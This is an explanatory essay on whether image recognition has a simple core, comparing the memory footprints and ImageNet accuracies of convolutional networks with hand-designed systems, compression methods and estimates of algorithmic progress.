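# Is there a simple algorithm for recognising images? Whether a classifier could match convolutional networks with a small fraction of their memory

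## The question and the terms needed to state it

Image classification means assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "coffee mug". Programs became good at it after 2012, when researchers turned to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), whose layers each apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Training on labelled photographs sets the numbers in these filters, called weights. Well-known CNNs have about 5 million to 140 million weights, and the task may not need so many.

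In a thought experiment from an online discussion of artificial intelligence, someone announces a new algorithm that classifies images as well as a convolutional neural network (CNN) but uses one hundredth of the memory. They say CNNs are wasteful because image recognition has a simple core, and anyone who finds that core can discard the rest. The question is whether this claim is believable.

The post's author posed the puzzle to ask whether intelligence itself might have a compact algorithm, so that one insight could make AI systems far more efficient almost overnight. Image recognition served as the analogy because it is a part of intelligence that machines already handle, and their use of memory and computation can be measured. The author expected readers to doubt that such an algorithm exists for images, since recognising a cat seems to take a lot of knowledge, and to doubt it for intelligence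 in general for the same reason. A commenter replied that gains of this size occasionally happen. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fitted a model to a hundred computer vision systems and estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months. At that pace, a hundredfold gain takes about five years. The estimate is only a rough guide here, because it concerns computation rather than memory and is based on older networks.

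### The task and its standard test

Showing that one classifier matches another requires a common test, and for CNNs that test is ImageNet-1K. It has been the main benchmark in computer vision since 2012, according to *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026). Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that the set has 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 for each of 1,000 categories, and 50,000 validation images, 50 per category. They gathered candidate pictures from search engines, using queries in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the intended object. Harder categories required more votes. For example, it might take five people to confirm that a picture shows a Burmese cat, but far fewer to confirm that it shows a cat.

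The categories come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and the team chose them so that none contains another. ImageNet-1K therefore has no "cat" category. It has separate categories for tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian cat, and for 120 breeds of dog, so a classifier must distinguish between similar animals to classify every image correctly.

The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's first choice is the correct category. Random guessing would score 0.1 per cent. The old ImageNet competition ranked entries by a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines as the share of images whose true category is not among the classifier's five best guesses. Figures from that period can therefore look better than top-1 figures would.

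Some of the labels are wrong, and estimates of how many vary widely. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 mistakes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives a figure of about 20 per cent for the validation set. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites 6 per cent, and 12 per cent for a sample of 13,450 pictures that mostly show wild animals. The estimates probably differ partly because people were checking for different things. The original workers judged whether the named object was in the picture, so "car wheel" would count as correct for a photograph of a racing car. Later annotators asked whether the label was the right one, or the only right one.

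This means that when two classifiers are compared on memory, a gap of a point or so between their scores may have little to do with how well either recognises objects. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions* adds that large models tend to reproduce the systematic mistakes in the labels. Some of a high-scoring network's memory may therefore store these mistakes, and a compact method would have to store them too to get the same score.

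### One photograph, from pixels to category

A computer stores a colour photograph of a tabby as a grid of points, each with three values from 0 to 255 for the strength of red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Researchers commonly resize ImageNet pictures to 224 by 224 points, the size used in *Translution* (2025), so each picture becomes 150,528 numbers. The classifier has to use these numbers to choose one of a thousand categories.

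Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* points out that no programmer ever got a computer to recognise cats by isolating what makes a cat a cat. Neural networks recognise them using many copies of a small operation called an artificial neuron. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a number called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training starts with random weights and, after each mistake, automatically adjusts them slightly in the direction that would have made the mistake smaller.

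One could connect every neuron to every pixel, but this would require a very large number of weights. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) calculates that if a tiny picture with 3,072 input numbers feeds 512 neurons, the first layer alone has more than 1.57 million weights and biases. For the photograph of the tabby, the same 512 neurons would need 77 million.

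Convolution avoids most of this by computing each output from a small neighbourhood and reusing the same weights across the picture. A filter of 3 by 3 points covers nine positions in each of the three colours, so it has 27 weights and a bias. The network applies these 28 numbers at each position in turn, producing a map of where the filter responds strongly. A layer with 64 such filters produces 64 maps and has 1,792 weights and biases. Reusing the weights relies on the assumption that a detector useful in one place is useful in the others, because an edge or a corner can appear anywhere in a picture.

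The maps, known as channels, become the input to the next layer. As *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information* (2026) explains, each filter in that layer covers a small neighbourhood but extends through all the channels, so it can respond to combinations such as a dark curve next to a patch of stripes. Many networks also have pooling layers, which shrink the maps by keeping, for example, the largest of every four neighbouring values. Pooling has no weights, so it adds nothing to what the network must store.

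ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, described in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025), is a current CNN of modest size. Its first layer divides the photograph of the tabby into squares of 4 by 4 points and computes 96 numbers for each, producing a grid of 56 by 56 positions with 96 channels. Four stages follow, and between stages the network halves the grid's height and width and doubles the number of channels, to 192, then 384, then 768.

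Within a stage, the network repeats a standard block. The block first applies a separate 7 by 7 filter to each channel, which brings in information from neighbouring positions. It then mixes the channels at each position, expanding them to four times their number and reducing them back to the original number. Finally, it adds the result to the block's input, so each block only has to compute a correction to that input.

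By the end, the network has turned the photograph of the tabby into a 7 by 7 grid with 768 numbers at each position. It averages each of the 768 numbers over the 49 positions, which leaves one list of 768 numbers for the whole photograph. A final layer has 768 weights and a bias for each of the thousand categories, which it uses to compute a score for each category. The category with the highest score is the network's top prediction.

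The network's features are the properties it computes on the way to its output. *Multiple View Neural Regression of a Facial Shape Model* (2026) gives the textbook account, in which early layers respond to line segments, deeper ones to parts of objects, and the deepest to whole objects. This is a reasonable first approximation, but training does not give the features names. People who say that a network has an "ear" feature mean that they looked at what makes a channel respond and found mostly ears.

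### Where the bytes go

Suppose a layer takes in C channels, puts out C channels, and uses filters of k by k points. Each of the C filters extends through all C input channels, so the layer has k²C² weights. With 3 by 3 filters and 256 channels that is 9 × 256 × 256 = 589,824. (Biases add 256 more, few enough to leave out.)

The same layer can also be split into two steps, as in the ConvNeXt block. A spatial step applies a separate k by k filter to each channel, which takes k²C weights. A channel-mixing step then combines the channels at each position separately, which takes C² weights. Lindeberg and colleagues give the total as k²C + C², which in the example is 2,304 + 65,536 = 67,840, or about one ninth of the standard layer. Channel mixing accounts for 97 per cent of these weights.

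The split layer can carry out only some of the computations that the standard layer can, so it is not a compressed copy of that layer. We have to train it to find out whether it is good enough to recognise tabbies.

The memory needed to store a network's weights depends on how many weights there are and how many bits each one takes. The usual format takes 32 bits, or 4 bytes. Quantisation means using fewer bits. Duarte (2023) notes in *Knowledge distillation*, part of a physics course on machine learning, that 16 and 8 bits are common choices.

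| Layer with 3 × 3 filters and 256 channels | Weights | At 32 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 589,824 | 2,359,296 bytes | 589,824 bytes |
| Spatial filtering and channel mixing separate | 67,840 | 271,360 bytes | 67,840 bytes |

The memory needed falls almost 35-fold from the top left of the table to the bottom right, using two well-known techniques and no new insight into how to recognise images. That reduction is still well short of a hundredfold, and it does not measure how much the two changes reduce accuracy.

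The same arithmetic applied to all of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny gives about 28.6 million weights and biases, concentrated towards the end of the network.

| Stage | Grid | Channels | Blocks | Weights in the blocks | Numbers leaving each block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 96 | 3 | 0.24 million | 301,056 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 192 | 3 | 0.92 million | 150,528 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 384 | 9 | 10.84 million | 75,264 |
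| 4 | 7 × 7 | 768 | 3 | 14.31 million | 37,632 |

Most of the remaining 2.3 million weights are in the layers between stages and in the final layer, which outputs a thousand scores. Half of the network's weights are in the last three blocks, where the grid is coarsest and there are the most channels. Channel mixing inside the blocks uses about 90 per cent of all the weights, while the 7 by 7 spatial filters, which people usually picture when they think of a CNN, use about 1 per cent.

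Networks differ widely in how much accuracy they achieve per byte. *MAPS* (2026), a study that tests vision models with artificial scenes, lists the weight counts and top-1 accuracies of a range of CNNs. The sizes below are calculated from those counts, taking a megabyte (MB) as a million bytes. The accuracies are those of the published networks and might not hold if the weights were reduced to 8 bits each.

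| Network | Weights | At 32 bits | At 8 bits | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.1 million | 244 MB | 61 MB | 56.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 million | 554 MB | 138 MB | 71.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 102 MB | 26 MB | 76.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 21 MB | 5 MB | 77.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 28.6 million | 114 MB | 29 MB | 82.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 88.6 million | 354 MB | 89 MB | 84.1% |

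AlexNet won the 2012 competition and started the shift to CNNs. VGG-16 has 26 times as many weights as EfficientNet-B0 but scores six points lower, so a network's size is at best a loose guide to how much memory the task needs. The claim in the thought experiment is much stronger if the comparison is with EfficientNet-B0, because one per cent of that network is 0.2 MB, while one per cent of VGG-16 is 5.5 MB.

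### Stored size, working memory and training memory

"Memory" in the thought experiment could refer to several quantities, and a method can be frugal with one of them and lavish with another.

Stored size is the number of bytes that must be in place before a new picture arrives: the weights, the code that applies them, and anything else the classifier consults. Working memory holds the intermediate results while the network processes one picture, and the next picture overwrites them. An engineer fitting a classifier into a small chip has to consider both, and in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny they peak at opposite ends of the network. A block in the first stage has 0.3 MB of weights at 32 bits but produces 4.8 MB of intermediate results when it expands its channels. A block in the last stage has 19 MB of weights and produces 0.6 MB of intermediate results at the same step.

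Training a network takes far more memory than using it. Besides the weights, the computer must store a correction for each weight, and the popular training method Adam also keeps two running averages per weight. For a network of 28.6 million weights, the weights, corrections and averages together take about 458 MB. To work out the corrections, the computer must also store intermediate results from many layers for a whole batch of pictures at once. Everything except the weights can be discarded after training.

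Stored size is the relevant measure for judging whether image recognition has a simple core. The doubt about the hundredfold claim concerns how much information a classifier needs to tell a tabby from a tiger cat, and a CNN holds that information in what it keeps from one image to the next. Working memory is worth reporting separately when a method saves storage by computing more, because a hundredfold cut in storage could come with a large increase in working memory.

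### What "simple core" can mean

People who disagree about a "simple core" sometimes mean different things by the phrase. It might mean a short program written by hand, with rules about whiskers and ears and no learned numbers. This is the most literal reading, and the approach it describes has the worst record in the history of the field.

"Simple algorithm" might instead refer to a short learning procedure. The code that trains a CNN is brief. It repeatedly shows the network pictures, measures the error and adjusts the weights. In that sense, image recognition already relies on a simple algorithm. But the procedure produces a list of millions of numbers, which the network needs to classify photographs.

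A simple algorithm could also mean one that uses a small set of reusable features. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 6,624 spatial filters in its blocks, and Lindeberg and colleagues study whether eight could replace them all. A positive answer would show that one part of the network can be simple, but the network would still need the weights that combine the filters' outputs.

The most straightforward reading of "simple algorithm" is a much smaller trained network, of the same kind as a CNN but with fewer or less precise weights, that gives the same answers. It would count even if nobody understood why it works.

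The thought experiment's claim is about bytes, so "simple algorithm" here means a method that matches a CNN's accuracy at a small fraction of its stored size. A handwritten program or a tiny trained network would qualify if it were accurate enough. A short learning procedure or a handful of filters would qualify only if everything else that has to be stored is small too.

A fair comparison must count every byte needed to classify a new image, because leaving some out makes the result easy to rig. This includes the code, whose size hardly matters beside 100 MB of weights but begins to matter when the weights shrink to a few hundred kilobytes. It also includes stored examples and, if a phone sends the picture to a larger model on a server, the server's weights. A program that names a picture by finding its nearest match among the ImageNet training images may have very little code, but if it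 stores 768 32-bit numbers for each image, it needs 3.9 gigabytes, plus the network that computes those numbers. A learning procedure that rebuilds its weights from the training photographs each time they are needed has to keep the photographs, which take up about 193 gigabytes uncompressed at 224 by 224 pixels.

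## The case that recognition needs a large store of knowledge

The author of the thought experiment doubted the hundredfold claim because of what it takes to recognise a cat. The reasoning has four steps:

1. No single simple property separates cats from everything else.
2. Networks recognise cats by means of many learned features, such as whiskers, ears, legs, fur, eyes and tails. People also draw on what they know about animals, bodies and moving objects.
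3. These features are separate pieces of information, so a classifier cannot work out some of them from the others.
4. A classifier that stores far less must therefore lose some of them, and some of its ability goes with them.

No single visible feature defines a cat. A Sphynx has no fur, a Manx may have no tail, and a photograph of a sleeping cat may show neither eyes nor whiskers. But networks may rely on texture or background instead of parts like these.

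The argument depends mostly on the claim that the features are separate, which the post assumes without much argument. Convolution is a reason to doubt it, because before anyone thought of sharing weights across positions, an edge detector for each part of the picture would have looked like a separate piece of information. There may be other repetition left to exploit. For example, a cat's left ear is roughly a mirror image of its right ear, and cat fur has a lot in common with dog fur.

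The argument also doesn't include an estimate of how large the store must be. One commenter agreed that vision relies on many rules of thumb but didn't know whether they amount to megabytes, gigabytes or terabytes. If recognising cats took a hundred features of a kilobyte each, the total would be 100 kilobytes, less than one per cent of the size of even EfficientNet-B0 with 32-bit weights.

In an exchange about distillation, the post's author conceded that networks often hold a lot of wasted information, though removing some of it may make them less robust. The author then defended only a narrower claim, that nobody could do better than memorising the features that make up a cat. That could be true even if 99 per cent of a network were waste, which would allow a hundredfold saving.

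### Tens of thousands of categories

Another argument is based on how many kinds of object people can recognise. In another online discussion, one participant guessed that some readable image classifiers, less accurate than neural networks, would take at most hundreds of lines of code. A second participant replied that this could not be enough, because people easily recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object and probably hundreds of thousands.

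A few hundred lines of code do seem too few to recognise ten thousand categories, because a program needs at least a short description of each. But a theory from psychology suggests that the descriptions might be very short. In *Recognition-by-Components*, Biederman (1987) proposed that people recognise objects as arrangements of simple volumes, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones, which he called geons. He argued that 36 geons are enough. For example, a cylinder with a curved handle on its side is a cup, and the same cylinder with the handle across the top is a pail.

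Biederman estimated that people know about 3,000 everyday categories of object, with about 10 distinguishable types in each, or 30,000 objects. He meant this as a generous figure, since it would require learning 4.5 new objects a day for 18 years. He then counted the possible arrangements of his 36 geons. Two geons can differ in relative size, in which one is on top, and in how and where they join, which gives 57.6 combinations on average. Two geons can therefore form 36 × 36 × 57.6, or about 74,600, objects. Adding a third multiplies this by 36 × 57.6, giving about 154 million.

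Picking out one of 154 million arrangements takes about 27 bits, so descriptions of all 30,000 objects would fit in about 100 kilobytes. A large number of categories does not by itself require a large store if one small set of parts can describe them all.

The calculation leaves out the memory needed to find the geons in a photograph, which could be far larger than the memory needed for the descriptions. Biederman noted that no computer could yet extract edges as well as a person. His scheme also ignores many of the distinctions needed for ImageNet-1K. A tabby cat and a Persian cat have much the same parts in the same places, and he gave colour and texture only a secondary role. When he counted categories in a dictionary, he left out the wood thrush because people can't readily tell it from a sparrow. A classifier for 120 breeds of dog can't leave out the breeds that are hard to tell apart.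 The breadth argument is therefore more convincing when it is based on fine distinctions than on the number of names.

### Sutton on the contents of minds

The best-known general statement of this outlook is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argues that methods exploiting growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries and build only methods that can discover this complexity for themselves.

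He says early researchers looked for edges, generalised cylinders (the volumes that a cross-section sweeps out as it moves along an axis) or SIFT features (a hand-designed way to describe small patches of an image). He says that the field has discarded all of these approaches and that modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

Sutton's essay only partly supports the case for a large store. He argues that learning and search, rather than people, should find the contents, but he doesn't say how many bytes the contents need. He also expects learning to find good approximations, and an approximation can be compact. If he is right, we should not expect anyone to write down a simple core by hand, though training might still find one.

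The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed with Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* within days of its publication. In *A Better Lesson*, he points out that people designed convolution to handle objects appearing anywhere in the frame. He thinks that making a network learn this too would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. The example matters for memory because building in one short fact about images made a huge number of weights unnecessary.

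Brooks also thinks that CNNs know too little. He describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says people don't make this mistake because they know stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour under different lighting. This could mean that a good recogniser needs a larger store of knowledge than CNNs have, or that CNNs lack another short rule like the one behind convolution.

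### What hand-designed systems achieved

People who think recognition needs a large store of knowledge can point out that able researchers spent decades trying to write down how to recognise things, and made little progress on ordinary photographs.

In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) divided the work of building a visual system among MIT's summer workers. By the end of July, the system was to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background. In August it would move on to cigarette packs and batteries, then to tools and cups. The final goal was to name objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known objects.

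The program was meant to find connected regions with constant surface properties, trace their outlines and list their properties. Rules would then match patterns in these lists. For example, the outline of one face of a cylinder consists of a line, a smooth convex curve, another line and a smooth concave curve, with opposite segments parallel. This procedure is close to what one might picture as a "simple core", and it suits cylinders. But a tabby's coat has no constant surface property, so the procedure would probably split the cat into dozens of stripes.

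The memo is a plan and reports no results. It is good evidence that clever people underestimated the problem, but it doesn't show that recognition needs a large store of knowledge, because a hard problem can have a small solution.

Geons were more successful in psychology than in engineering. Biederman and his colleagues showed 48 people line drawings of 36 common objects for a tenth of a second each. People named objects correctly almost 90 per cent of the time even when the drawings had only three or four of the six or nine parts the objects needed to look complete. But artists had made those drawings, and a computer would have to extract the lines from a photograph itself. Biederman also acknowledged that none of his experiments tested his particular set of geons, or even whether the number of parts has a limit.

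The most successful compact system of the period, described in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), detected only upright faces seen from the front. It examines windows of 24 by 24 pixels at every position in a picture and at several scales. Its features are simple differences in brightness. Some subtract the total brightness of one rectangle from that of a neighbouring rectangle of the same size, and others use three or four rectangles.

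A window allows about 160,000 such features, far too many to compute for every window. Viola and Jones used a training method called AdaBoost, which picks one feature at a time. After each choice, it gives more weight to the examples that feature misclassified, so the next choice depends more on them. The first feature it picked compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter, and the second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

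The detector arranges its features in a cascade of 38 stages, and a window must pass every stage to count as a face. The first stage has two features and rejects about half of all windows without faces while keeping nearly all the faces. The second has ten features and rejects 80 per cent. Because the stages' pass rates multiply, a series of modest stages can make a very good detector. If each of ten stages keeps 99 per cent of faces and 30 per cent of other windows, the cascade keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of faces and 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, of the other windows. The complete detector matched the best systems of its day and processed 15 small pictures a second on an ordinary computer.

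The face detector has 6,060 features. Storing the shape, position, threshold and weight of each might take 15 bytes, or about 90 kilobytes for the whole detector. AlexNet takes 2,700 times as much at 32 bits per weight. So a recogniser for one useful category, in one pose, can be tiny. People chose the rectangles and the cascade by hand, but the features and their thresholds came from training on 4,916 faces and a very large number of other windows.

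But recognising a thousand categories with separate detectors of this size would take about 91 MB, more than four times as much as EfficientNet-B0 at 32 bits. The network uses about 21 kilobytes per category because its categories share features. The tasks differ, since a face detector must reject almost all of its input and a classifier only has to choose from a list. Even so, the design closer to the post's picture of separate pieces of knowledge takes more memory.

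The same method works on cats, up to a point. PyImageSearch describes two cascades for cat faces that Joseph Howse trained for OpenCV, a free library of vision software. One of them adds diagonal features, which Howse says make it sensitive to ears and whiskers. The cascades found the cats in all four of the tutorial's pictures, but several readers reported no detections, and one commenter said that changing one setting worked for their picture. The cascades can also mistake human faces for cat faces, so Howse recommends running a human face detector as well and discarding any cats that overlap with people. Neither he nor the tutorial gives an accuracy figure. The cascades aren't designed to detect cats facing away from the camera.

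### The cat-or-dog test

In 2007, telling cats from dogs seemed hard enough for computers that Elson, Douceur and colleagues, a team including Microsoft researchers, proposed it as a security check. In *Asirra*, website visitors had to pick out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs, supplied by a pet adoption site with three million pictures. People passed 99.6 per cent of the time in under 30 seconds, or about one mistake in 3,000 pictures. The team expected a computer to have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing. That figure presumably assumes further safeguards, because guessing at random would succeed once in 4,096 attempts.

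A year later, a hand-designed attack did much better than expected. In *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, Golle (2008) trained support-vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, on measurements of the photographs' colour and texture. They were 82.7 per cent accurate on single pictures (another version of the abstract gives 80.6 per cent). The probability of getting all 12 right is about 0.827¹², and Golle reports 10.3 per cent. An earlier estimate for attacks of this kind was 0.2 per cent.

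This result gives some support to both sides. The attack classified most pictures correctly without any description of an ear or a whisker, so part of the task needs much less knowledge than people had assumed. But it still got about one picture in six wrong, on a choice between two animals where guessing would get half right. The knowledge needed to get from 83 per cent to human performance may take up most of the memory. Golle's abstract gives no stored size, so we can't tell from it how much memory the easier part took.

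### Were the systems before AlexNet smaller?

By the time of the ImageNet competition, few researchers were still trying to model whole objects. The University of Amsterdam's *A Brief History of Object Classification and CNN's* describes the bag of visual words, the approach that replaced such models. A program summarises many small patches of a picture using a hand-designed method such as SIFT, which records the directions in which brightness changes, usually as 128 numbers. It assigns each patch to the nearest of a few thousand typical patches, called "words", and counts how often each word occurs. A trained classifier then uses only these counts, without the positions of the patches.

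Fisher vectors refine this by recording, for each word, how the patches assigned to it differ from the typical patch, both on average and in their spread. This gives the classifier more information but makes the description of each picture much longer. With 256 words and 64 numbers per patch, common settings at the time, the description has 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers. A classifier for a thousand categories then needs 32,768 weights per category.

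The sizes below are estimates of what these systems had to store, based on typical settings for these methods. Actual competition entries often combined several such systems.

| System for 1,000 categories | Stored numbers | At 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 visual words, one set of weights per category | 4.5 million | 18 MB |
| Fisher vectors for the whole picture | 32.8 million | 131 MB |
| Fisher vectors for four regions of the picture | 131 million | 524 MB |
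| AlexNet | 61.1 million | 244 MB |

Some visual-word systems needed more memory than the first row suggests, because certain kinds of support-vector machine have to store the word counts of many training pictures. The counts for each picture take 16 kilobytes, so storing them for 100,000 pictures takes 1.6 gigabytes.

Russakovsky and colleagues report that AlexNet's team had a top-5 error of 16.4 per cent in the 2012 competition, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which combined several kinds of Fisher vector. The winning entry averaged five networks, so it was not small either. Cees Snoek, whose group at Amsterdam had won with visual words in earlier years, returned from the conference and told his colleagues, "throw out our software, we have to switch to CNN's".

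AlexNet beat its strongest rivals, which were of similar size, because the features it learned in training were better than their hand-designed descriptions of patches. The 2012 result therefore provides very little evidence about whether accuracy needs memory. It does fit the case for a large store in one respect, because even the "hand-designed" entries, in which people had designed the method for describing a patch, relied on millions of learned numbers to distinguish a tabby from a tiger cat.

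### If a simple method existed, would someone have found it?

Another argument is that a simple method probably doesn't exist, because researchers have worked on recognition since the 1960s and nobody has produced one, even though it would be very valuable.

How much this proves depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the probability we gave to a simple core before looking at the history, and d the chance that researchers would have found it by now if it existed. After their failure, the probability should be p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). If we start from even odds, the failure lowers the probability to 9 per cent when d is 90 per cent, but only to 41 per cent when d is 30 per cent.

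For a short set of rules that a person could write and understand, d is probably high. Many people looked for rules about edges, surfaces and parts, and they had good reason to publish anything that worked. But researchers who designed features by hand had only a few years to test their ideas on a million labelled photographs, because the ImageNet competition began in 2010 and most of them gave up hand design after 2012. They were also competing on accuracy or speed, and few had much reason to care how many bytes their classifiers stored.

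For compact methods that nobody could easily read, d is harder to judge. A 200-kilobyte program is 1.6 million bits long, so there are 2 to the power of 1.6 million possible programs of that length, most of which people would never think of writing. In an online argument about general intelligence, one participant said that if a simple, efficient and widely useful problem-solving algorithm existed, people would already have discovered it by hand. The other pointed out that a very simple machine can run any program, but that doesn't make the useful programs easy to find. Makers of phones and cameras have strong reasons to want small classifiers, but their engineers have mostly looked for them among trained networks.

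Language models could widen the search for a simple algorithm, because they can write and test far more code than a human team. One could ask a model to write an ImageNet classifier as ordinary code, with no trained weights, and to keep revising it as long as its score improved. There appears to be no published attempt at this from 2025 or 2026, so the approach does not yet provide evidence either way.

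Such a program could still be large. The commenter who made the argument from breadth imagined replacing a network of 100 million weights with five million lines of Python full of meaningless variable names. At 40 bytes a line, that is 200 MB, half the size of the network at 32 bits per weight. To meet the hundredfold claim, the program would have to fit in 4 MB, or about 100,000 lines. It would also have to be tested on photographs not used in revising it, since 100,000 lines could hold many rules that fit only the pictures used to write them.

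## The case that a far smaller classifier is possible

Some readers of the post thought engineers had already achieved the saving it treated as incredible. One commenter wrote that if the post were right, the field of model compression couldn't exist. Engineers routinely shrink image-classifying CNNs to 10 per cent or even 1 per cent of their size so that they run on phones, and the commenter said this isn't very hard in practice.

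The post's author answered that distillation, as they understood it, removes redundant weights and doesn't find a more efficient way to represent the data. A distilled CNN is still a CNN, so the argument about features would apply to it too. The commenter replied that this might describe pruning but not distillation, which trains a new, small network to imitate the outputs of a large one. The commenter also accused the author of moving the goalposts, since no saving can count as evidence against the post if every saving is treated as the removal of waste.

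The complaint is fair, because a phone's owner doesn't care whether the saving comes from a new kind of representation or from removing redundancy. But the commenter didn't say how much accuracy the small networks kept, or whether they started from a large network like VGG-16 or an already compact one like EfficientNet-B0.

The author withdrew the post, conceding that it was badly put together, but still couldn't see why anyone would believe the person in the thought experiment.

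### One leap or many small gains

Another commenter would have believed them, and expects an interesting new algorithm to cut the use of computation, data or memory by several orders of magnitude. They gave as examples CNNs and backpropagation, the method for working out how to correct each weight during training. They added that transformers, a newer design in which every part of the input can influence every other part, had recently done the same for the computation and data used in training.

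The author doubted that transformers had saved that much. The author accepted that efficiency improves enormously over the long run, but said that insights "trickle in slowly" and that it would be strange for one person or small team to transform computer vision all at once.

The commenter gave an example of a single insight that could bring a sudden gain. Ordinary training uses only how the error changes as each weight changes. Newton's method also uses how the weights interact, so it can reach a good solution in far fewer steps, but each step takes roughly n³ operations for n weights. A practical way to multiply matrices in about n² operations might make these steps fast enough to use, and the commenter thought it would probably come from one person or team. The author replied that such a breakthrough is possible, but this is no reason to expect it by default.

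The example is also about computation. For ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, going from n³ to n² operations per step would cut computation by a factor of about 28.6 million, but the trained network would still have 28.6 million weights. During training, the table of interactions between weights would take up about 3.3 million gigabytes.

By the end of the exchange, nobody denied that classifiers could shrink a great deal. The author still thought that a sudden hundredfold gain was unlikely, and that no method could do better than memorising the features of a cat. The commenter still thought that good new algorithms normally produce gains of this size. How suddenly the gains arrive matters for forecasting AI, but it has little bearing on whether image recognition has a simple core, because a classifier reached through many small improvements is just as small as one discovered all at once.

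Both sides can cite convolution as evidence. That one idea greatly reduced the number of weights a network needed, but the field didn't feel its full effect until the breakthrough of 2012, more than twenty years after LeCun and colleagues had a convolutional network reading handwritten digits in 1989.

### Measured progress in vision

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimate in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months. They fitted a formula that predicts a classifier's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from its year, the computation used to train it and the number of training images. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this doubling time is 4 to 25 months, so a hundredfold saving in computation might take about two to 14 years.

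Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms were responsible for about 65 per cent of the drop in error between AlexNet and ResNet-50, and extra computation for the rest. They found no clear reduction in the number of training images needed, and they didn't measure memory. A well-known formula for language models includes the number of weights, but they replaced that number with training computation because it fitted their data better.

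Their result can't show whether progress came in leaps, either. The formula assumes a constant rate of improvement, and they warn that their data are too poor to test this assumption.

The gain also depends on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu describe earlier work by Hernandez and Brown (2020), who rebuilt 15 published networks and found that the best needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to match its performance, a halving every 16 months. In Erdil and Besiroglu's own model, the halving time is 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy and less than one month at 88 per cent, because older methods would need vast amounts of computation to reach the higher score.

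Some of this progress may not help anyone who wants a small classifier. Andrej Karpathy tried a miniature vision transformer that used the same amount of computation as the 1989 digit reader, and it did badly. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that newer designs may owe part of their success to running on bigger computers.

The weight counts given earlier allow a rough estimate of how fast memory use has fallen. EfficientNet-B0 (2019) has one 26th as many weights as VGG-16 (2014), so the count halved about every 13 months. Measured from AlexNet (2012), it halved about every two years. At those rates, a hundredfold reduction would take between 7 and 13 years. These figures understate the progress, because EfficientNet-B0 is also more accurate than both older networks. But three networks are a very small sample, and VGG-16 had unusually many weights.

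About 124 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights are in the three layers after its last grid. Later networks, such as ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, average the grid first and need only one small final layer. This simple change saves a lot of memory, and it didn't require a better understanding of what objects look like.

Outside vision, large gains are common but far from universal. Sherry and Thompson (2021) reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, and found that algorithms had improved little or not at all for about half of the problems they studied. The algorithms that did improve typically did so as fast as computer hardware, or faster. So the commenter's expectation is reasonable for a field that is already improving, as vision is, but not for algorithms in general.

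### The argument from physics

We can't tell from past savings how much more could be saved. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) gives a more general reason to think that recognisers can be small. It begins with how large a classifier might have to be.

There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale pictures with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness per pixel. A rule for telling cats from dogs has to give each picture a probability of being a cat. If the rule follows no pattern, it can only be written down as a list of all these probabilities. The number of entries in that list has about 2.4 million digits, while the number of atoms in the universe has about 79.

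Compression wouldn't help with most of these rules, because there are far fewer short descriptions than rules. Two pixels, each black or white, can make four pictures. There are 16 ways to sort those pictures into cats and non-cats, so specifying one way takes four bits, one for each picture. With n pixels it takes 2ⁿ bits, which exceeds the number of atoms in the universe once n is above 260. Fewer than one rule in a million can have a description more than 20 bits shorter than that. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the same point about sequences in general, and argues that real problems are rare exceptions whose shared structure suits neural networks.

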